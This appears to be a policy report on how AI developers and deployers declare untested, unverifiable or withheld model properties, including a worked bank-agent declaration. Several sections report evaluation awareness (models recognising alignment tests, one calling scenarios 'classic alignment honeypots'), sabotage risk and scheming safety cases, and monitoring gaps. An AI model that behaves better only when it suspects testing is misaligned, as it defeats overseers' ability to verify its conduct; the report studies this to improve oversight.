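The rules differ in what they require and in who receives it:

| Rule | Who receives the information | Test results | Limitations | Untested properties | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases | Yes | Yes, including uncertainties and conditions | No list | Voluntary way to meet legal duties |
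| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | Yes | Known or foreseeable ones | No list | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Public | Summaries | Mainly restrictions on use | No list | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public and state authorities | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | No list | Due to start in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Auditors and company boards | No clear public duty | No clear public duty | No clear public duty | Voluntary, with standards due in January 2027 |
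| OCC framework | Bank examiners | Evidence scaled to the consequences | Permitted uses | No list | Non-binding |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | FDA and device users | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, as a known limitation | Recommendations, but the FDA reviews most devices |

Under rules that require test results, a developer gets credit for the tests it ran, and readers have to notice for themselves which ones it didn't run. Rules that require known limitations go further, but a developer can shorten its list by looking for fewer problems. Requiring a list of every untested property wouldn't work either, because the list would be endless. Regulators would have to name the properties that matter for each kind of use and require developers to report on each one, even if only to say that nobody has tested it.

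## What AI developers say they have not tested or cannot verify

AI rules seldom require a list of untested properties, so most declared gaps appear in documents that developers write themselves. The main document is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Some developers also publish separate risk reports. Two of the clearest statements about gaps are in corrections that developers made days after publication.

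### Missing cards and partial tests

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, and critics told Fortune (2025) that the company had broken promises made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later published a card, which an AI governance expert called meagre. Fortune also reported that OpenAI released no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, the company said, it was "not a frontier model".

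A more recent case, GPT-5.4 Pro, is harder to confirm. gentic.news describes an analysis on the forum LessWrong that found no system card for the model, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The analysts thought it was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, and they knew of no safety tests on it. But OpenAI might have run tests and kept the results private. Without a card, outsiders can't tell whether tests are missing or just unpublished, so they don't know whether to ask OpenAI to run tests or to release results.

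Developers also rely on tests of related models. Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report once per model family. The governance expert objected that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model.

Anthropic handled this more openly in 2025. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It applied the same conclusion to future models within a stated scope. That is an inference about models nobody had tested, but if the scope is precise, a reader can check whether a new model falls outside it.

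A test can also cover less of a system than readers assume. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update*, a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that discussed the system for monitoring the model. Three days later it corrected the report to make clear that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for weaknesses, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Declaring this gap is useful because readers now know which claim to discount, whereas anyone who read only the first version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

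OpenAI made a broader correction in September 2026, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It clarified which alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) it had built after training the model, and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

That warning would be equally true of any model. A model that misbehaves in none of 300 independent tests could still misbehave about 1% of the time, by the same calculation used for borrowers who never default. At a million uses a day, that would be 10,000 incidents daily. Even this figure assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. The warning would help deployers more if it named the settings OpenAI left out.

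AI developers have less developed tests for some risks than for others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. Google described its approach to a fifth risk, misalignment, as exploratory. Misalignment is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A reassuring result on misalignment therefore deserves less weight than one on the other four.

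### When a low score understates a model

A test shows what a model did with the instructions, tools and time the testers gave it. The test under-elicits the model if better instructions, better tools or more time would have improved the result. A strong score shows that the model can do the task, but a weak score may only mean that the testers didn't find an approach that worked.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts models in unfamiliar environments. Its organisers, quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, report that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99% with another. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous skill, a developer that saw only the first score might have concluded that the model was some way from mastering it.

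Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model trained to decline dangerous questions may still know the answers, and someone who gets around its training could obtain them. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes in some of its tests of dangerous knowledge. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20, OpenAI would record a score of 70, a cautious upper limit for that test. The adjustment doesn't show how many of the remaining 30 questions the model could have answered with better tools.

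Anthropic's biology trials for Claude Mythos 5.2 had a similar problem. Teams used the model on research problems for up to 16 hours, and graders scored their reports, according to the system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams also had serious trouble with the software and tools, and Anthropic did not necessarily attribute this trouble to the model.

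Faulty tools could therefore partly explain the low scores. Anthropic also found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered, and better software might not fix that. Anthropic declared the tool problems, which gave readers a reason to treat the scores as a minimum. Repeating the trial with working tools would show how much the tools affected the scores.

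Under-elicitation is therefore partly untested and partly unverifiable. Developers can test further by trying another harness, giving the model more time or letting outside experts attempt the task. But no one can show that they have found the best possible method, so no one can verify that a model could never do better.

### Claude Opus 4 and the dangers that nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because its tests could not settle whether the model needed them. Its policy required the safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. The safeguards were meant to make the model harder to steal and to block requests for help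 with such weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten chemical and biological evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They included expert red-teaming, questions on virology, and a trial of whether the model helped people work out how to acquire a biological weapon.

If a developer adds safeguards only after proving that a model is dangerous, a weak or unfinished test lets it release the model without them. Under the rule Anthropic followed, a developer that is uncertain has to use safeguards until it can show they are unnecessary. Similarly, EU banks have to add a margin to a risk estimate when their data are poor. But safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate work, since a filter may block a scientist's harmless question.

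Anthropic releases models with safeguards even when it is uncertain what the models can do. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company held its judgment on biological risk "with some uncertainty" and kept the safeguards. It also raised its estimate of alignment risk to "low" because it had become less certain, not because it had seen the model do something worse.

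Anthropic now sells its most capable model in two forms, both built on the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Drug and device regulators also restrict who may use a product when its risks are uncertain, but here the developer judges how large the risk is and decides who qualifies.

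Anthropic decided that version 5.2 did not cross its second, higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that the company hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Readers can see that the evidence is uncertain, but nobody outside the company can tell whether an estimate of 30 days would have changed the decision.

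### Models that recognise tests

Testers usually assume that a model will behave in ordinary use as it did in the test. Evaluation awareness weakens that assumption, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Testers would then learn little from good results about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voices suspicion that it is being tested than other recent Claude models do. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

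Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. Taken at face value, the result puts the rate of misbehaviour below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 960 scenarios, and would have behaved differently without that suspicion, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. With no misbehaviour in 40 scenarios, the rate could be as high as 7% at the same confidence level.

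That reading is pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Anthropic asks for this in its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should act. A count of suspicions therefore doesn't measure the important thing, which is how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines another of Anthropic's measures in detail. Investigators used tools that show some of a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice.

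| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or more |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic's 43% is compatible with the British institute's 96%. The institute counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic counted those in which this awareness seemed to influence what the model did. They also used different scenarios.

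cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair complaint, because the answer affects how far a deployer should discount the results. A model that suspects a test might be on its best behaviour. It might also treat the scenario as a game and do things that it would avoid if it thought real people could be hurt, in which case the tests would make it look worse than it is.

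Other developers face the same difficulty. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined Meta's Muse Spark, the model's reasoning mentioned Apollo by name and described the scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", meaning situations that testers design to tempt a model into misbehaving.

Researchers are trying to make the property testable. The AI Security Institute has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments, so that models have fewer clues that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They examined separately how readily models treat a scenario as a test and how well models can tell tests from real use. The distinction matters because a model that never mentions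 testing might still be able to recognise a test.

Researchers can also sometimes alter a model's internal activity directly, for instance to weaken the signals it uses to detect a test, and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the access to do this, and that without it they and governments may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control. The method would give a deployer better evidence than a count of how often the model appears to suspect a test. However, researchers may not find all of these internal signals, so a model that passes could still have detected the test.

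Monitoring models in ordinary use would avoid the problem of artificial tests, but the AI Security Institute reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. For now, the behaviour of a highly test-aware model when it believes nobody is testing it is best described as unverifiable, though better methods could change that.

### Evidence that METR saw and the public did not

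The clearest recent example of withheld evidence concerns how quickly AI is speeding up its own development. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for over eleven weeks, where they reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear measure of success.

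Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains how uncertain that estimate is. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main calculation, from benchmark scores, gave 1.9, but other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The published report lacks most of the evidence that might help a reader choose within that range.

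Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster. The redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

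The reason is plausible. A detailed account of which methods had worked could help a rival move faster, which might increase the risks that METR was assessing. But secrecy also benefits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't judge how much of the information would have been dangerous to publish. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

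METR declared the gap unusually well. It negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the redacted evidence exists, roughly what it covers and who has seen it. But METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

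The public has to trust METR's judgment instead. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it had free use of the company's models. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could lose it future access to companies, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

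Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic presumably knows the split, so this is probably withheld evidence too.

Companies sometimes leave their own doubts out of what they publish. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than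 the public wording.

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it presented an open question as settled. Saying that the factor might exceed two would have told rivals very little about how to build a better model, so the reason Anthropic later gave for redacting METR's report would hardly justify this omission.

The omission concerned a question that could affect the company's safety obligations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

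### How outsiders rate the disclosures

Outside reviewers use different methods and rate different things. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, compared the dangerous-capability tests that seven companies had reported for their leading models. It looked at which tests each company described, whether the company gave numerical results, and whether those results were compared with human or AI performance. For chemical and biological risks, it rated the detail reported for Claude Opus 4 as high and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate. It found no such tests reported for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

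The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 version also recorded details of how companies had run their tests, such as whether a model could execute code during a hacking test. These details help a reader judge the risk that a test understated what the model can do, known as under-elicitation. But a company could get a high rating for detail by describing ten tests thoroughly, without mentioning an eleventh that it had skipped.

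*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a 2026 analysis of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, applies a more demanding test. It examines whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and finally to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has to trust the company's judgment, even if the document is candid and detailed. Anthropic's account of the biology trials for Mythos 5.2 would do poorly at the first step, because it gives the 15 working days and the conclusion but not the rule that connects them.

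METR can go further, because it sometimes sees the private evidence. It assesses whether a report contains adequate information and whether the analysis is rigorous. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests.

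A company's openness also affects how much criticism it receives. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It lists no similar review of another developer's risk report, although it has tested OpenAI's models and internal monitoring. Anthropic's documented shortcomings may therefore partly reflect the access it gave. A deployer who compared companies by counting their published faults could prefer a company that had allowed no outside review.

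## How AI deployers should declare untested and unverifiable properties

A developer's system card describes a model, but a deployer puts that model into a particular product for particular people. A bank that gives its customers an AI agent has evidence gaps of its own, such as how the agent treats someone who is confused about a debt, and the bank may be the only organisation that knows about these gaps. AI rules don't yet include a form for declaring them, but drug, device and bank regulators have already developed most of what one would need.

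### What the declaration should contain

Before launch, the deployer should fill in a declaration for each gap where an unfavourable answer would change the decision to deploy or the limits on use.

The table lists the fields and the case behind each. The last column shows whether the recommendation rests on evidence or analogy. Nobody has tested the whole form on AI deployers, so even where there is evidence, it supports only the idea behind the field.

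| Field | Case behind it | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The property, written as a question | EU specific obligations, with an explanation of what each study will answer | Analogy |
| Its kind (untested, unverifiable or withheld) and the date of that judgment | Separate EU routes for unfinished trials and for trials nobody can run | Analogy |
| Why the gap exists | EU exceptional circumstances, where the company must give verifiable reasons | Analogy |
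| What the deployer did instead | The Animal Rule, where the company must explain why animal results should hold in people | Analogy |
| The strongest claim the evidence supports | Upper bounds on default rates for borrowers who have never defaulted | Evidence: the bound is mathematics, provided the tests resemble real use |
| Uses the deployer rules out or limits | The narrowed approval of the Wingspan stent | Mostly analogy: patients within the limits had fewer early strokes, but there was no comparison group |
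| Extra safeguards | Closer monitoring of American bank models before validation is finished | Analogy |
| For an untested property: the study, its owner, its due date and the consequence of missing it | US confirmatory trials, and ECB limitations that last until the bank has made its repairs | Evidence from drugs that early starts bring earlier answers; analogy for the rest |
| For an unverifiable property: the substitute evidence and the review date | Yearly EU reviews under exceptional circumstances | Analogy |
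| For withheld evidence: who holds it, who has seen it and how far the decision depends on it | METR's account of what Anthropic redacted, which no regulator required | Analogy |
| Events that reopen the decision | Updates to Model Reports under the EU Code of Practice | Evidence that models change while their names stay the same |
| What the deployer tells users | Plain statements about unproven drugs | Evidence from experiments with readers, though about medicines |

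A deployer has an incentive to call an untested property unverifiable, because it then doesn't have to run a study. The declaration should therefore name the methods the deployer considered and explain why each would fail. If a test would cost £40,000, that may be a reason to leave the property untested for now, but the property is still verifiable.

The deployer could also adjust its standards after seeing the results. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer could choose a definition of loss or a margin that favours approval. It recommends declaring the definitions and the decision rule before anyone reads the results, so the description of the study should include both.

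### A bank's customer-service agent

A hypothetical bank plans to launch an agent on 1 March 2027 to answer customers' questions about their accounts and block lost cards. The bank expects 2 million conversations a year. It defines a harmful answer as one that could cost a customer money or reveal someone else's information. Its staff then hold 3,000 test conversations and find no harmful answers.

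The calculation that banks use for borrowers who never default puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. In 2 million conversations, that would be up to about 2,000 harmful answers a year, though the real number may be far lower. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 clean tests, so the bank has run just enough tests to make the claim.

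The ceiling also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes one model that produced gibberish in 6.10% of its responses, and another that produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. How the two models compared depended on the definition of failure, so the bank has good reason to set its definition first.

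Here is how the bank might declare two of its gaps:

| Field | Harmful answers to ordinary customers | Help for a determined fraudster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How often does the agent give real customers a harmful answer? | Would the agent help a fraudster if the model believed the conversation was real? |
| Kind | Untested on 1 March 2027 | Unverifiable with the methods available on 1 March 2027 |
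| Why the gap exists | No real customer has used the agent yet | The model may recognise a staged fraud, and real frauds are too rare for random checks to measure |
| What the bank did instead | Staff held 3,000 test conversations | Specialists staged 40 frauds |
| Strongest claim | In conversations like the tests, fewer than about 0.1% of answers are harmful, at 95% confidence | The agent refused to help in all 40 staged frauds, which sets no limit for real ones |
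| Limits on use | No advice on investments or debts | No payments, password resets or changes of address |
| Safeguards | Customers can always reach a person, and the bank repays losses from wrong answers | A separate program checks the customer's identity before the agent can see an account |
| Study or substitute evidence | Staff review 6,000 random conversations from the first three months | Staff investigate every fraud that involved the agent |
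| Owner and date | Head of customer service, results due 30 June 2027 | Head of fraud prevention, review due 1 September 2027 |
| If the date passes | The agent only drafts replies, which staff must approve | The agent loses access to accounts |
| Events that reopen the decision | A new model version, language or tool, or a cluster of complaints | A new model version or tool, a confirmed fraud, or a better way to test |
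| What customers read | "We do not yet know how often this assistant makes serious mistakes." | The same notice, with advice to check with staff before making a decision about money |

The bank also decides in advance what result would end the launch. If staff find no more than one harmful answer among the 6,000 conversations, the upper limit on the rate stays below 0.1%. If they find two, it rises just above 0.1%, and the agent goes back to drafting replies. A senior manager should sign for the 0.1% limit, because whether it is acceptable depends on how much the mistakes would harm customers, which can't be settled by statistics.

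If no one has recorded the results by the deadline, the software automatically restricts the agent. The bank therefore has to act to keep the agent running, just as a drug company has to act to keep a conditional authorisation in the EU.

### Why more tests may not help

If the bank ran 30,000 tests without a harmful answer, the ceiling would fall from about 2,000 cases a year to about 200. But this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real conversations, and that the model behaves the same way in both.

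Tests are often less independent than they look. Suppose staff wrote 300 templates and made ten versions of each. If the agent handles one version well, it will probably handle the other nine well too, so the 3,000 tests provide less information than 3,000 unrelated ones. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of versions per template and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree. With ten versions and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 3,000 tests are worth about 1,580, and the ceiling rises to roughly 3,800 cases a year. The correction is approximate, but more exact methods also raise the ceiling.

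More tests don't help with the kinds of conversations they leave out. If staff test only in English and 5% of conversations are in Polish, they can't use the results to put an upper limit on harmful answers in those 100,000 Polish conversations a year, even if they run another 27,000 English tests.

This may be a common problem. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. By one measure of wording and one of meaning, requests within the collections were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. However, the real questions came from ordinary use, so the collections might still resemble what attackers write.

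Extra tests can also be useless if the model recognises them and behaves better. The bank could then have three million clean results and still not know how the model behaves with customers.

The bank's review of 6,000 real conversations avoids much of this problem because it samples the use that matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some problems may appear only in real use, so pre-release tests can't be expected to find them. But customers bear the risk while the bank gathers the sample, so the bank needs the limits and safeguards from the first day. It is also possible that even a large random sample will contain no cases of fraud.

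For rare dangers, the bank may learn more from better testers than from extra tests. It could plant a weakness in a copy of the agent and ask specialists to look for it. Suppose they report a weakness in 90% of attempts on the faulty copy and wrongly report one in 10% of attempts on a sound copy. If they examine the real agent and find nothing, the odds that it has such a weakness fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 clean results from ordinary tests would provide equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

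If the specialists also report a weakness in 85% of attempts on the sound copy, finding nothing in the real agent lowers the odds that it is faulty by only a third. A high success rate at breaking agents is therefore weak evidence of testers' skill unless they can also tell sound agents from faulty ones. The whole attempt counts as one test, however many questions the specialists ask. If the real agent recognises the attempt when the faulty copy did not, the clean result is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

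Researchers are also looking for ways to measure failures that are too rare to count. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that 2,000 runs typically produce no failures, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate but not the rate itself. The method makes the failure more common by reversing the effect of a model's fine-tuning (its later, specialised training). Researchers measure the failure rate in the altered model and use it to estimate the rate in the original. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually can't alter it this way, but the provider could. If the method works for the bank's kind of failure, the rate is no longer unverifiable, and the bank should set a date for measuring it.

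### Gaps that come from the provider

The bank didn't build the model, so it should start with the provider's documents and copy out every declared gap that matters for its agent. EU law should make this easier, because it requires providers to pass on information that gives a "good understanding" of the model, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Companies can also agree in writing to share more, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). If the bank buys its agent from a software company, it should require that company to pass the information on.

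When the documents don't mention a property, the bank should write "untested or withheld", ask the provider which applies, and set a deadline for the answer. In the meantime, it should limit the agent as if nobody had tested the property.

Even a detailed system card may describe a different version of the model from the one the bank is using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they received was the one the provider had evaluated. One DeepSeek model name covered ten successive releases in nineteen months. A hosting company can also change how a model behaves. Microsoft, for example, adds content filters by default to OpenAI models on its Azure service.

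One researcher scored the providers and a second checked the evidence. The scores were based mostly on public documents, so a large bank might get better guarantees in a private contract. It should at least choose a fixed version where the provider offers one, and record that version in the declaration. It can also rerun the same 300 test conversations every week. A sudden change in the answers would show that something had changed, but wouldn't identify what it was.

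Abraham and Bucknall suggest how providers should respond to such changes, and a deployer can adapt their scheme to define which events reopen its decision. A large shift in what the model can do or refuses to do leads to a full new evaluation. If the model's answers to a fixed set of questions drift, the provider updates the documents. If the provider changes a component, such as a filter or the standing instructions, it logs and discloses the change. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and they warn that a provider could tune a model to the fixed questions while its other answers drift.

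The bank is best placed to test whatever depends on its own system, such as whether the agent shows one customer another's balance, blocks the wrong card or keeps to the bank's rules in a long conversation. Providers may have little evidence on these questions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found agent-specific system cards for only four products, and an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and freedom the deployer gives it.

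Past incidents can suggest what to test. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) analysed 336 public reports of AI agent failures and found that tests consisting only of attacks miss failures that involve no attacker. The bank's tests should therefore include an honest customer who mistypes an account number as well as a fraudster. The reports can't show how often agents fail, because people publicise only some failures. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge this conflict of interest.

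The bank should check its contract before it starts testing. Six of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* restricted benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad clauses about competing products. A bank that tests its own agent is hardly a competitor, but written permission would confirm that it may run the tests.

### What published proposals cover and leave out

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A card is a short document about what a model is for and how well it works, including for different groups of people. *Machine Learning Model Card*, a template for these cards, tells developers who can't determine a risk to note that they considered it but that it remains unknown. The developer declares the gap this way but doesn't have to promise to close it.

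*What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 model cards and found that the limitations and evaluation sections were among those developers filled in least often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards and found that developers frequently mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% had safety information. But the warnings were often as vague as "may generate harmful content", with no account of the tests or the failures that developers had seen. The paper proposes a safety card that would also identify which earlier models influenced a new one, which would help a deployer trace the gaps it inherits.

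A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. In some safety cases, the writers also record doubts about their own argument, called defeaters, and try to resolve each one or explain why they can accept it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly small doubts add up. Its example is a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks, with seven parts that must all hold. Being 95% confident in the whole fragment requires being 99.3% confident in each part, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. The paper also notes that a developer can often be more confident in a weaker claim. The bank makes a weaker claim when it claims a limit on harmful answers in conversations like its tests,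 instead of claiming that the agent is safe.

Recording a doubt isn't enough if nobody assesses how much it matters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. DeepMind openly listed several doubts but did not estimate their size or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers also wanted DeepMind to say what behaviour would make the argument invalid. They held the argument to the standard for a real deployment decision, although DeepMind may have meant it only as research.

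The review took about four person-months, which is too much for most chatbots. A bank could still record and weigh its doubts without writing a full safety case, and it should keep that record up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI developers for concentrating on release, when engineers in other industries maintain safety cases from a system's design until its retirement. It also warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision that managers have already made.

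*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is more practical for individual tests. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of an AI model's chemical and biological knowledge. Under these criteria, developers should state which version they tested, how uncertain the result is, what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether their experts disagreed. The standard covers how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is or which other tests the developer skipped.

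*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports stated concretely what would have proved its conclusions wrong, which is one of the standard's most useful criteria. All three came out before STREAM, so this doesn't show that developers had rejected it.

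Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, offers a template for reporting tests that found no harm. It includes the number of independent tests, the upper limit on the rate of harm and the claim that the result supports. If a danger is too rare for any practical number of tests to detect, the developer has to say so and name the other evidence it relies on. This is close to declaring an unverifiable property. But neither Kaur's template nor STREAM includes an owner and a due date for a missing test, or a consequence if the test is late. The drug and banking cases are the most useful for filling these gaps.

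*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically collects published results and flags what is missing, which is meant to spare people from filling in forms. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the results it tracked, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had nothing to compare them with. The system can find missing details about a published test, but it can't determine which unpublished tests a particular bank needs.

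### Objections

Follow-up studies of drugs take years, but a provider may replace a model within months, so a promised study might end after the model has been replaced. The bank can avoid much of this problem by committing to study the property rather than a single version of the model, and repeating the study on each new version with the same questions and pass mark. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that researchers can fix a protocol for models that don't exist yet. The researchers registered their protocol in March 2026 and ran it on six models that came out later. Their study concerned research methods, not safety, but the procedure would be the same.

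Many AI studies are also much shorter than drug trials. At two minutes per conversation, one person could review the bank's 6,000 conversations in 200 hours, or about five working weeks. But some questions take years to answer, such as whether customers who rely on the agent end up deeper in debt. Even with a better form, the bank will have retired the model by the time it has the answer.

A bank might also use its declaration to avoid responsibility by telling a customer who lost money that it had warned of the gap. The invented bank's promise to repay losses is meant to prevent this. The promise is analogous to a supervisor's capital charge in that it leaves the cost of the gap with the bank. A signed and dated declaration could also count against a bank, because it shows what managers knew at launch. Nobody knows yet how courts would treat one. The bank's lawyers may respond by making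 the wording as vague as possible, and a deployer that declares a gap could face more legal trouble than one that never looked for gaps.

Some declarations would help attackers. If a bank announced that it had never tested its agent against forged documents, fraudsters would know to try them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports, show them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers should say that the restricted evidence exists and what part it plays in their argument. The bank could give its full declaration to its auditor and supervisor, though customers would then have to trust them about details customers could not see. If naming a gap would itself invite an attack, the bank should switch off the affected function until it has been tested, since fraudsters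 may find the weakness anyway.

Long lists of gaps go unread. In the FDA's experiments with short adverts, few people clicked for more information, and Chae and colleagues found safety information buried in general documents. Customers should therefore see two or three plain sentences about the gap that could hurt them most. Staff who supervise the agent need to know its limits and safeguards, and only auditors need every field. Even a short notice may change little, as the Procampa experiment with doctors showed. A limit built into the software, such as the ban on payments, protects customers who don't read the notice.

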